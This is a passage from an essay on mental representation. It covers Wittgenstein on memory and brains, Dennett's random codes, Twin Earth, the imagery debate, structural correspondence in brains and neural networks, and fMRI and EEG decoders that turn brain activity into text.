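Wittgenstein was describing a possible plant, and no fact about beans shows that it is impossible. The use of DNA supports him on one point, since biologists usually identify a species by comparing a sequence with those of known plants, not by deriving the shape of the leaves from the chemistry. But the comparison works only because something in the seed differs from one species to another, and Wittgenstein's seed has no such difference. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, allows that one can imagine intelligent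 behaviour with no regular brain processes behind it, and that this may involve no contradiction. But he finds it incredible, given modern neuroscience, that our own behaviour might be like this. The same judgement seems right for the seed.

Some commentators think Wittgenstein meant something milder. According to Moyal-Sharrock, he never denied that thinking and remembering need brain activity. He rejected the idea of a copy, meaning a structure in the brain that matches a particular thought or memory. Sutton (2014), in *Remembering as Public Practice*, notes that the jottings leave room for experience to change the brain, as long as we don't mistake the change for the memory itself. He also reports David Stern's suggestion that the jottings are like the starting state of a neural network and the recital is like its output.

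This is a good account of the jottings, but it doesn't fit all the remarks around them. In remark 609 Wittgenstein says that physiologists may be unable to investigate some psychological phenomena because "physiologically nothing corresponds to them", and "nothing" is much stronger than "no copy". Raleigh makes the related point that researchers who model memory with neural networks are investigating it physiologically, so their success can hardly vindicate Wittgenstein's suggestion that such investigation may be impossible.

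In *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life* (2004), McDonough thinks remark 608 makes no claim about chaos in the brain. In the English translation, Wittgenstein asks why the system of impulses should continue "in the direction of the centre". Most commentators take the centre to be the brain, and Colin McGinn thinks Wittgenstein is suggesting that a brain might turn out to be oatmeal. In a later article, *Spengler, Wittgenstein and the Emergence of Language and Thought*, McDonough replies that the impulses are orderly and are leaving the brain, so the centre they are heading towards must lie in the outside world. He takes this centre to be everyday human life and its history, from which he thinks thought and language emerge.

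McDonough's reading makes good sense of the comment about the history of the seed. But in the German text, which the Wittgenstein Project publishes online, Wittgenstein asks why the system should continue "in zentraler Richtung" (in a central direction) and does not use the noun "centre" here. His phrase sounds more like following the impulses back inwards. The remarks that follow are also plainly about the nervous system.

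Wittgenstein seems to have had no settled view. Raleigh quotes the *Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, in which Wittgenstein allows that experiments might establish a correspondence that lets us find thoughts by observing the brain. In remark 557 of *Zettel* itself, he imagines people who can watch each other's nervous systems and reliably tell real feelings from pretended ones. He finds it easy to imagine them acting on what they saw without any scruples. Dennett's scientist hoped to do something very close to this with Sam the art critic.

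### Nine light bulbs

An example from Dennett helps to make precise the claim that no rules connect the jottings with the text. A row of nine light bulbs has 2⁹ = 512 patterns of lit and unlit bulbs, enough to stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. In binary notation, 000000001 is 1, 000000010 is 2 and 000000100 is 4. From these three examples, an outsider can guess that each bulb has twice the value of the one to its right, and that the values of the lit bulbs are added together. If so, 000000101 is 5 and 100000000 is 256. The outsider can check the guess on a few more patterns and then read all the others.

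Now suppose that someone assigns the numbers to the patterns by lottery. The row still carries 9 bits of information, since anyone with the complete list can tell which of the 512 numbers a pattern stands for. But knowing part of the list helps very little in working out the rest. An outsider who has learned 256 of the pairs, half the list, knows only that the next new pattern stands for one of the other 256 numbers. Elimination alone has reduced their uncertainty from 9 bits to 8.

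There are 512! (512 × 511 × 510 and so on down to 1) possible lists, so specifying which one is in use takes log₂(512!) bits, or about 3,875. The lottery is extremely unlikely to produce a list that has a short description, as binary does. Fewer than one list in a million can be described in under 3,855 bits, whatever language we choose for the descriptions, because there are fewer than 2³⁸⁵⁵ descriptions that short.

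So a record without rules is not mysterious. If there are finitely many marks and texts, one can always list which marks go with which texts, and that list is in a sense a rule. But there may be no shorter way to state the connection.

A code like this would defeat Sam's scientist, who could infer almost nothing about the hidden belief from a thousand open ones. This is why Dennett's first condition is a generative grammar.

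Codes can also be partly random. Suppose the leftmost bulb is lit for every number from 256 upwards, and the rest of each number's pattern is assigned by lottery. After a few dozen examples, an outsider can tell whether a new pattern stands for a high or a low number. Their guesses at the number itself will be right about once in 256 attempts instead of once in 512. Doing twice as well as chance is evidence of a real regularity, but nobody would call it reading the numbers. Likewise, a decoder trained on brain scans may beat chance on new sentences because it has picked up a partial regularity, without being able to read the sentences themselves.

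Each case in a random code can still be learned separately, from what it does. Suppose the bulbs control a robot in a warehouse with 512 numbered bays. An investigator could light a pattern, see which bay the robot drives to and record it. After 511 trials the list would be complete. Dennett fell back on this one-at-a-time translation at the end of his essay.

The robot, however, needs the list as much as the investigator does. Its wiring has to send each pattern to the right bay, and if the assignment is random, specifying that wiring takes about 3,875 bits. With thirty bulbs there are over a billion patterns, and the list would fill about 3.8 gigabytes. If people can think indefinitely many thoughts, their brains cannot have a separate arbitrary code for each. Dennett says that the brain obviously uses unlearnable codes at some levels, where they carry very specific and limited information.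 The arithmetic suggests that it could not rely on such codes alone, at least for thoughts as varied as ours.

A brain could still combine an arbitrary vocabulary with a regular grammar, as DNA does. Each group of three letters in a gene stands for one of twenty amino acids or for "stop", and biologists could not work out which from the shape of the letters. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract some RNA made of one repeated letter, and the extract produced a chain of a single amino acid. The full table of three-letter groups has only 64 entries, and this experiment supplied one. Once biologists had the rest, they could work out the protein from almost any gene, including genes nobody had studied.

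Even a short key can be hard to discover from examples, as ciphers show, so an outsider might fail to extrapolate from a code that the brain itself handles easily. Examining whatever responds to the code would help. Someone who studies only the jottings is missing half of the system, the man who made them. He may make different marks if he hears the same text again on another day, in which case the paper by itself might carry no information about the text, like a message whose key changes every time. But a neuroscientist can, at least in principle, examine both the stored trace and the rest of the brain that responds to it. If there is a key, it should be somewhere in the brain. So Wittgenstein's analogy between the paper and the nervous system fails at an important point, although finding the key might be hopelessly difficult in practice.

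### Whom we were speaking of

Even the state of the whole brain might not be enough to show whom a thought is about. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that even God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose Anna lent ten pounds to Peter and has never heard of his identical twin, Paul. When she thinks "He still owes me ten pounds", the face she pictures looks just as much like Paul's as Peter's. Her thought is about Peter because she met him and lent him the money. If she had lent the money to Paul instead, and her brain had ended up in exactly the same state, she would be thinking about Paul.

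The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes the same, and people there also call it "water". Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, and has an exact double on Twin Earth. (The double can't really be exact, because human bodies are mostly water, but philosophers generally ignore this.) Putnam argued that when Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, and when his double says it he is talking about XYZ. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs. If they are right, two brains can be physically identical but contain different thoughts.

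Raleigh thinks Wittgenstein was not making this point with the seeds. In some versions of the example, two seeds that are alike inside grow into different plants under the same conditions, whereas Oscar and his double make the same sounds and would react in the same way to the same circumstances. Twin Earth therefore sets a more modest limit on mind-reading. Someone who understood Oscar's brain completely could predict everything he would say and do about the liquid in front of him, but could not tell from his brain which liquid it was.

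One response is to look for a kind of content that Oscar and his double share. Philosophers call it narrow content, and Fodor defended a version of it for some years. It would explain why the two men behave alike, and a brain reader could aim to recover it. But it is hard to put into words. "Water" doesn't express it, and neither does "the clear liquid in the lakes around here", because "here" refers to a different place for each of them. A decoder that outputs English sentences will have the same problem.

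A better response is to give the reader information about where the thinker lives and what has happened to them. When a letter reads "Come on Tuesday" without specifying which Tuesday, we check the postmark rather than call the letter illegible. Similarly, someone who knew Anna's history could work out that she is thinking about Peter, even from a brain state that fits both twins. A reader who knew nothing about human life probably couldn't work out her thoughts from her brain, but no human reader is in that position.

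I think this is right as a reply to Putnam, but it means the reader supplies part of the content. Suppose researchers trained a decoder on Oscar, labelled one of his brain states "water", and then used the decoder on his double. It would output "water" again. The researchers would naturally take this to mean H₂O, and they couldn't discover their mistake from the scan without also finding out which planet the man came from.

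However, knowing the surroundings does not help in Sam's case, because everyone already knows which paintings he is talking about. The question is whether he thinks they are any good.

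## Mental images: the theory that representations are copies

Wittgenstein's jottings look nothing like the text they help the man remember. Through most of the history of philosophy, people assumed that the mind instead works by taking copies. Aristotle thought that the senses receive the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring. Medieval philosophers built on this, as Cummins (1989) describes in *Meaning and Mental Representation*. They held that the same forms of redness and roundness that make a ball red and round also shape the mind of someone who sees it, and that the person's idea is of a red ball because it shares those forms.

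David Hume kept the theory that representations are copies but dropped the forms. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he divided experience into impressions, such as the sight of a red ball, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. People can rearrange the copies, so Hume could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, but the simple parts come from impressions. He allowed one exception. A man who has seen every shade of blue but one could lay out the others in order, notice the gap and imagine the missing shade. Hume thought this case too unusual to justify changing his theory.

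Taken literally, the copy theory is false, because nothing in the brain turns red and round when someone thinks of a red ball. But a representation can copy only some features of a thing, as a map copies a city's layout but not its bricks. In the 1970s psychologists found evidence that mental images preserve shape and distance in roughly this way. This started the imagery debate, which has never quite ended.

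### Turning and scanning

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

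When the two objects had the same orientation, subjects took about a second to answer "same". The time increased linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, although it changes a flat drawing of the object much more. All the subjects said that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. If so, they turned it at about 60 degrees per second. There is no obvious reason why larger angles should take longer if people instead compared the objects by listing their bends.

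In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball asked eleven students to memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, such as a hut and a lake. The 21 distances between pairs of landmarks were all different. The students pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. The time they took increased almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

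A second group pictured the same map but only had to decide, as fast as possible, whether the named landmark was on it. The correlation fell to 0.09. This makes it unlikely that the first group was working through a memorised list of landmarks, since the second group presumably had the same list.

Some of the results fit the idea of an inner picture less well. A third group mentally zoomed in on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view. Their times also rose with distance. A bigger picture should take longer to cross, but this group was not significantly slower than the students who had pictured the whole island. In another experiment, people imagined simple faces at full size or half size. The larger faces took longer to scan, but the difference was smaller than doubling the length should have produced.

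### Morse code in a box

The best-known critic of inner pictures was Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who often worked with Fodor. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) asks us to imagine a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. An engineer who opened the box would find no mechanism behind this pattern, because the box is transmitting English in Morse code and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If someone fed it text in another language, the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring.

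Pylyshyn thinks that experiments on imagery have mostly discovered patterns of this kind. People know that a speck takes longer to cross a larger island. When a psychologist asks them to imagine it crossing, they simulate what they would see, so they wait longer to press the button when the island is larger. Their times reflect tacit knowledge, which they use without stating it, and are not evidence about the format of the image.

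If the times come from fixed machinery, changing what people believe should not affect the times. In an earlier paper, Pylyshyn argued that changing the instructions and details of the task does alter the results, for both scanning and rotation. A course on the teaching site FutureLearn describes a particularly clear case in which two groups learned the same map, but one read that two landmarks were 20 miles apart and the other that they were 80 miles apart. The group given the longer distance took longer to scan between them. If the students had been inspecting an inner picture, it should have been the same size in both groups, and the scanning times should have been the same too.

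The result damages Kosslyn's interpretation. The group with the correlation of 0.09 doesn't help it, because people who aren't simulating a journey have no reason to wait. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual mental imagery and visual perception*, later found that scanning times rose with distance at comparable rates whether people scanned a pattern in a mental image or one in front of them. Pylyshyn could reply that a good simulation would produce the same result, though people would have to know their own scanning speeds rather well.

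The rotation results are harder to explain away. In the island experiment, a student can do the task perfectly just by waiting for a plausible time. Shepard and Metzler's subjects had to find out whether two objects matched, which they could not have done by waiting longer for larger angles, and they were right almost 97% of the time.

Cummins gives an example of what special machinery for images might do. Someone draws two figures on transparent sheets, lays one sheet on the other and turns it until the figures match or clearly never will. They don't have to calculate where each corner goes, because the sheet is rigid and all the corners turn together. A system that stored the figures as descriptions would have to calculate this. Pylyshyn's default assumption, his "null hypothesis", is that the brain has nothing like the transparent sheet, and that thinking in images uses the same form of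 representation as any other thinking but is about how things look. He admits that he does not believe this in his "heart of hearts", but he complains that nobody has yet specified how the form would differ.

### Imagined pictures in the visual cortex

The obvious place to look for the transparent sheet is V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. V1 is laid out roughly like the retina, so neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in V1. If imagining a scene produced a similar pattern there, the picture theory would be true in a fairly literal sense.

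*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews two decades of attempts to find out. In one experiment, researchers modelled how V1 and other visual areas respond when people see pictures. People then recalled one of five artworks they had memorised, and the researchers used the model to pick it out from random photographs, doing much better than chance. Even signals from V1 alone, or from its neighbour V2, were informative.

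Other results are less favourable. One team trained a decoder to recognise four categories of object from the brain activity of people looking at them. It recognised imagined objects about half the time, against 25% by chance, but it relied on areas further along the visual pathway. In the areas laid out like the retina, the team could decode only what people saw. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* also finds the literature divided, and suggests that this may be because early visual cortex is involved only when a task requires fine detail.

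Aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will, is the most awkward case for the picture theory. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chang and colleagues decoded from V1 what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, but the patterns did not match those produced by seeing. A decoder trained on one and tested on the other was right 43.9% of the time for people with ordinary imagery and 26.2% for those with aphantasia, which was no better than chance. So V1 can contain information about an imagined thing even when the person experiences no image and the pattern does not resemble the one caused by seeing it.

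The newest evidence comes from single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from these neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that about 40% of the neurons became active again when the patients imagined objects they had seen, with responses similar to the original ones. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity.

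This result fits Hume's theory in that it suggests that imagining reuses the states involved in seeing, but it does not show that those states look like the objects they represent. According to *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, the preprint of the study, about 80% of the visually responsive neurons use an "axis code", in which each neuron registers how far an object lies along one dimension of a space of possible objects. A bird or a saxophone is a point in this space, and the point is not shaped like the object. The dimensions also came partly from the researchers, who described the neurons' activity with features taken from an artificial neural network, as Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) explain in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*.

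Programs that turn brain scans into photographs don't settle whether mental images are copies, because most of them use an image generator that can draw a convincing photograph from very little information. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers obtained impressive reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and choosing the best. The programs also do much worse when people imagine things than when they see them. With MindEye2, human judges picked the correct reconstruction over a decoy 83% of the time for seen pictures and 57% for imagined ones, where guessing would give 50%. For imagined simple shapes, the figure was 50.2%.

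Even a high score can be misleading. Suppose the test pictures fall into ten equal categories and a decoder recovers only the category. When it has to choose between the right picture and a random alternative, the alternative comes from a different category nine times in ten, and the decoder chooses correctly. The tenth time, both pictures are in the same category and it has to guess. Its score is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, even though it has read only something like the word "bird" from the brain.

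*AVID* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no pictures. Nine people lay in a scanner for about 67 hours in total with their eyes closed and imagined scenes from spoken descriptions. Early visual cortex supplied only about 5% of the locations the decoders used. The reconstructions were poor, though the best showed recognisably the right kind of scene. The brain seems able to imagine a scene without forming much of a picture of it in V1.

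### What resemblance cannot do

Even if neuroscientists had found perfect pictures in V1, it wouldn't follow that the pictures represent things by resembling them. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance is symmetric but representation usually is not. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke, so the Duke resembles the portrait, but he does not represent it. Hardly anything represents itself, although everything resembles itself perfectly. Two cars from the same assembly line resemble each other far more than a portrait resembles its subject, but neither car represents the other.

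Fodor developed a different objection in *The Language of Thought*. A picture of John with a bulging stomach fits the thought that John is fat, but it also fits the thoughts that he is standing up, that he is wearing a coat and that somebody needs a larger coat. Someone can have one of these thoughts without the others, so the picture alone can't be what makes it that thought. Other thoughts don't fit any picture. Pictures, like weather maps, can't express "not", and it is hard to see how they could express "If John is fat, he will need a larger coat." An artist could put a cross through the picture of John to mean "not", or an arrow between two pictures to mean "if", but crosses and arrows are symbols, and the viewer has to know what they mean.

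Goodman's objection shows that resemblance is not enough for representation, but resemblance could still be part of the explanation. Fodor's objection shows that some thoughts are not pictures, which is a problem only for someone who holds, as Hume did, that all thoughts are pictures.

### Mirrored relations

In the modern copy theory, a representation need not share the properties of what it represents. Williams and Colling (2017), in *From symbols to icons*, defend a version in which the relations among inner states mirror the relations among things. A map of London works because its dots stand in the same spatial relations to each other as the stations do, though the dot for King's Cross is nothing like a railway station. Inside a brain, the relations need not be spatial. Rats have "place cells", neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and, roughly speaking, the pattern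 of which cells tend to be active together mirrors the layout of the surroundings.

Williams and Colling answer Goodman by adding a third element, the system that uses the resemblance. A map of London resembles London, itself and every other copy of the map. But a traveller uses its resemblance to London to get to King's Cross, and that is why it represents London. Their slogan, "no representation without exploitation", restates the earlier requirement that information be used and not merely carried.

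The idea can be stated exactly. Let S be a set of inner states and T a set of things. Write d_S(s, s′) for how different two states are and d_T(t, t′) for how different, or how far apart, two things are. A one-to-one mapping f from S onto T is a structural correspondence if there is a positive number c such that, for every pair of states s and s′,

d_T(f(s), f(s′)) = c · d_S(s, s′)

The number c allows for a change of scale, as on a map. For relations other than distance, such as "comes before", the requirement is that the relation holds between two states exactly when its counterpart holds between the things they map to. Brains and maps distort, so in practice one looks for the mapping with the smallest total error:

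E(f) = Σ [d_T(f(s), f(s′)) − c · d_S(s, s′)]²

where the sum runs over all pairs of states.

Without some restriction on d_S, this condition is too easy to satisfy, as the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Given any four neurons and any four cities, we can pair them up and define the "distance" between two neurons as the distance between their cities. The neurons then mirror the cities perfectly, but we learn nothing about the brain from this. The theory must count only differences that the system itself responds to, so it needs the requirement of use to answer Newman as well as Goodman.

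The repaired theory partly answers Fodor. If a rat's inner map guides it to food, we don't have to decide whether the map really represents "the food is north of the nest" or "the nest is south of the food". But the theory still has trouble with "not" and "if". Williams and Colling accept that maps are better or worse rather than true or false, which seems right for navigation but wrong for the belief that whales are not fish.

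### Four feeders

How much could an outsider learn from such a structure? Suppose a rat lives in a room with four feeders, A, B, C and D, and a researcher has recorded the four patterns of brain activity that stand for them. The researcher has a plan of the room and knows how much each pattern differs from the others, but not which pattern stands for which feeder. The patterns can be matched to the feeders in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

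If the feeders stand at the corners of a square with four-metre sides, there are four distances of 4 metres and two diagonals of about 5.7 metres. If every label in the correct matching moves one corner clockwise, all the distances still fit. They also fit after two or three such moves, and after any reflection of the square, so eight matchings fit equally well. The researcher began with log₂24, or about 4.6 bits of uncertainty, and still has log₂8 = 3 bits. The structure has revealed only which patterns stand for diagonally opposite feeders.

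Now put the feeders in an irregular arrangement. Measured in metres from one corner of the room, A is at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3) and D at (0, 1). The six distances are all different:

| Pair | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| A and D | 1 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A and B | 4 |
| B and D | 4.1 |
| C and D | 4.5 |
| A and C | 5 |

The two most similar patterns must stand for A and D, and the two least similar for A and C. The pattern in both pairs is therefore A. The other pattern in the most similar pair is D, the other in the least similar pair is C, and the remaining pattern is B. Only one of the 24 possible matchings fits, and the researcher has found it without watching the rat visit any feeder.

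The researcher still needed to know which room the rat was in, because the same patterns would fit a room with the same proportions at half the size, much as Oscar's thoughts about water fit two planets. Distances also do not distinguish a layout from its mirror image. In the rotation experiment, an arm of cubes and its mirror image have the same distances between their parts, but Shepard and Metzler's subjects could tell the two apart. Whatever they were turning in their minds must therefore have contained more than distances.

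Noise can also make it impossible to tell which matching is right. If someone moved one feeder in the square by a centimetre, seven of the eight matchings would strictly speaking be wrong, but no brain recording would be precise enough to rule them out.

### Structure in trained networks

Neuroscientists compare structures of this kind with a method called representational similarity analysis. They show a person or animal a set of pictures, record the brain's response to each and calculate how much each response differs from every other. With 92 pictures this gives 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 numbers. They do the same for a second system, such as another brain or an artificial network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of numbers. The systems can have different numbers of neurons, or none, because the method never directly compares responses across systems. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte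 and colleagues used it to compare the responses of monkeys and people to the same pictures.

A high correlation shows that two systems treat the same things as similar, but not that either system uses those similarities. A camera would presumably match V1 fairly well, since both respond to light and dark in the same places. Williams and Colling therefore seem too quick to take the method's popularity as a sign that neuroscience has come round to the copy theory. Researchers using the method also don't read anything off the responses, because they already know which picture caused each one and so never have to search for the mapping f.

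A search would be worthwhile if different systems reliably ended up with the same structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that AI models converge on a shared model of the world as they improve, even if one is trained on pictures and another on text. In one test, they took captioned pictures, found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues were unsure whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

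*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later found that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. The same items were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed. If that is right, a reader can't generally count on distances like those in the feeder example.

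In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues nevertheless translated text embeddings between models without a dictionary. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers had embeddings from two models but did not know of any passage that both models had embedded. They trained a translator to produce outputs that looked like genuine embeddings from the second model, preserved the similarities among the originals, and could be translated back into the originals. For the best pairs of models, the translations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

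This is an impressive demonstration that structure can replace a codebook, but the result is a translation from one set of numbers into another. People can use it to find out what a passage was about only because they already know how to interpret the second model's embeddings.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) comes closer to the feeder problem. Lässig trained thousands of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig then shuffled the units and kept only a table of how similar their incoming weights were to each other. The task was to work out from this table which digit a given unit stood for.

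A decoder trained on the tables of 800 networks, labelled with the right answers, got about 25% right on new networks, where chance was 10%. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, it got about 75% right. On untrained networks it did no better than chance. The ordinary and dropout networks recognised digits almost equally well, so the difference in decoding accuracy could not have been predicted from their performance.

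Lässig also matched the tables directly. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the units and chose the one closest to an average table from five networks whose units he had labelled. This identified 38% of the units in ordinary networks and 100% in those trained with dropout. The trained decoder had therefore missed information that an exhaustive search could use. In the ordinary networks, many wrong orderings fitted almost as well as the right one, as they would in the slightly crooked square. With only two units from a dropout network, matching did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in either order.

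Lässig takes the results to show that relations inside a network can fix what its parts represent, without an outside convention. He answers the objection that his decoders are outside interpreters by saying that they discover structure rather than impose it. He is right about the structure, but the labels came from networks whose outputs he already understood, and a table of similarities doesn't explain what a seven is. The study also examined the networks' weights rather than their activations, so it identified the job of each unit, not what a network was registering at a particular moment.

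### Reading without a grammar

If the copy theory were true of some part of the mind, reading that part would mean finding the mapping f. There would be no inner words to pick out and no grammar to learn, so Dennett's first condition would not apply. A reader could still interpret states that nobody had recorded before, which was the purpose of the condition. In the irregular room, a new pattern that corresponds to 2 metres from A and 2 metres from B can only stand for the point halfway between them. Similarly, the place of Hume's missing shade of blue among the other shades is enough to identify it, which may be why the man can imagine it without copying it from something he has seen.

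Even with the mapping, the scientist could not tell from a point on the rat's inner map whether the rat expects food there, wants to go there or remembers having been there. For Sam the art critic, the scientist would look at whether his son's paintings lie closer to those he plainly admires or to those he plainly despises. If they lay among the despised ones, that would be some evidence that Sam is pretending to like them. But the scientist would first have to check that Sam uses this ordering to judge paintings, and that his son's paintings are not grouped with the despised ones simply because both groups are mostly of boats.

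## Brain scans turned into sentences

Dennett's scientist needed a Rosetta Stone, a large set of brain states paired with known beliefs. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin made something similar using podcasts. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (US National Institutes of Health [NIH], 2023) reports that three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and that the team used the scans to build a separate decoder for each person. When the same people heard new stories, the decoders turned their brain activity into continuous text. For the words "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet."

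### Guessing the words and checking the scan

The scanner used fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. After a burst of neural activity, the signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. English speakers say more than two words a second, so over twenty words can affect each image. Working backwards from one image to twenty words is hopeless. Rainey (2024) describes in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* how Tang's team instead worked forwards, from words to scans.

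They first used a GPT language model to convert the training stories into lists of numbers that reflect what the words mean in context. Then, for each voxel, they fitted a formula that predicts its signal from those numbers. Together these formulas make up an encoding model, which predicts the scan that any given sentence would produce in that person's brain.

To decode a new recording, the decoder uses a language model to generate several candidates for the next word. The encoding model predicts a scan for each candidate, and the decoder compares the predictions with the real scan. It keeps the few word sequences that fit best, extends each with new candidates and scores them again. A sequence that fit well at first can drop out later if its continuations fit badly.

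Transcripts are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the original. The driving example shares only the word "yet" with the original. Correcting it takes six replacements and three deletions, or nine changes for a seven-word original, an error rate of 129%. Andy Matuschak gives a rate of 92–94% in his notes on the study and calls such figures misleading, because the decoder is meant to capture the gist. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. People who read only the decoded version of a story could answer nine of sixteen comprehension questions about it.

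A decoder can get the gist of a thought and still get the thought wrong. In another of the university's examples, the speaker didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away, but the decoded text begins "Started to scream and cry". The decoded text kept the topic but dropped "whether", and in both examples "I" became "she". These are only two hand-picked examples, but words like "whether" and "not" account for much of the difference between a sentence and a picture.

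### What the language model supplies

Bayes' rule separates the contribution of the brain from that of the language model. If w is a sequence of words and r is the recording, then

P(w | r) ∝ P(r | w) · P(w)

The left side, the probability of the words given the recording, is proportional to how well the words predict the recording times how probable the words were beforehand. Only the first of these two factors depends on the brain.

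Suppose someone hears "The vet bit the dog". The encoding model's predictions may depend mainly on which things a sentence mentions, so that the recording fits "The dog bit the vet" equally well. If the language model rates the second sentence as fifty times more probable, the decoder will favour it by the same ratio. The decoder will still be right about most stories, because dogs bite vets more often than vets bite dogs. An earlier decoder, described in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018), used no grammar and represented the meaning of a sentence as the average of the meanings of its content words. These averages were enough to tell even similar sentences apart, but they are identical for the two sentences about the vet.

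In Tang's decoder, the language model also determines which words the decoder considers. Choosing one word out of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If the language model narrows the choice to 20 equally likely words, the recording has to supply only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The other 11.3 bits come from knowledge of English and of stories. If the right word is not among the 20, the decoder can't choose it, even with a perfect recording.

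The team had also trained their language model on 240 other stories from the podcasts used in the experiment. Rainey points out that the shared style makes the guessing easier. He concludes that the system only labels brain states and does not recover meanings from the brain. He is right that fluent text is no evidence of fluent brain activity, but his conclusion goes too far. A decoder must have found some regularity in how the brain responds to meaning if it can produce a suitable label for a sentence that nobody had paired with a scan before.

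Researchers have started to measure the two contributions separately. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a system that extracts keywords from EEG, a recording of voltages on the scalp, and has a language model write a sentence around them. Control comparisons showed that the EEG supplied information about the particular sentence, but the paper describes the recovered content as compressed meaning, not complete sentences. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person reading about 240,000 words over roughly 49 hours. The decoder identified words better than chance. Jain had to separate this result from the decoder's ability to follow the context of the story, and from an advantage, unrelated to the brain, that it got from the positions of words in the sequence.

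### Describing silent videos

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, tried to limit the language model's influence. Six native Japanese speakers each spent about 17 hours in an fMRI scanner, mostly watching some 2,000 short silent videos. Online workers had written twenty English captions for each video, and a language model converted the captions into numbers. Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict these numbers from the scans. To describe a new video, his system starts with a meaningless placeholder and revises it over a hundred rounds. In each round, a second language model suggests words, and the system keeps the versions whose numbers are closest to those decoded from the scans.

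When Horikawa compared the descriptions with the captions of a hundred videos, the descriptions matched the right video about half the time, against 1% by chance. Participants also closed their eyes and recalled videos, and for the best of them the decoder identified nearly 40% of the recalled videos, although it had been trained only on scans of people watching. Participants read a cue before each recall, and scans taken while they read it gave worse results, close to chance for most of them. This suggests that the decoder was picking up the memory rather than the cue.

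The decoder was evidently not detecting English sentences in the participants' heads. One participant had limited English, and removing the brain's language areas from the analysis left accuracy for watched videos at almost 50%.

The source of the descriptions' grammar is less clear. When Horikawa shuffled the words in a description, it fitted the brain data less well. This is partly to be expected, because the search had picked the original order for its fit. But shuffling also made it harder to identify the video by comparing the description with human captions, so the order contained information about what people saw. When Horikawa trained decoders on shuffled captions, they produced jumbled words from the same brain activity. He takes this as evidence that the second language model was not imposing its own grammar. It also means that whether the output was in sentences depended on the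 training captions.

The videos showed mostly ordinary scenes, so we can't tell from them whether the brain data could override an expectation. Horikawa says it remains unclear whether the method would work for "a man bites a dog".

### Words spoken inwardly

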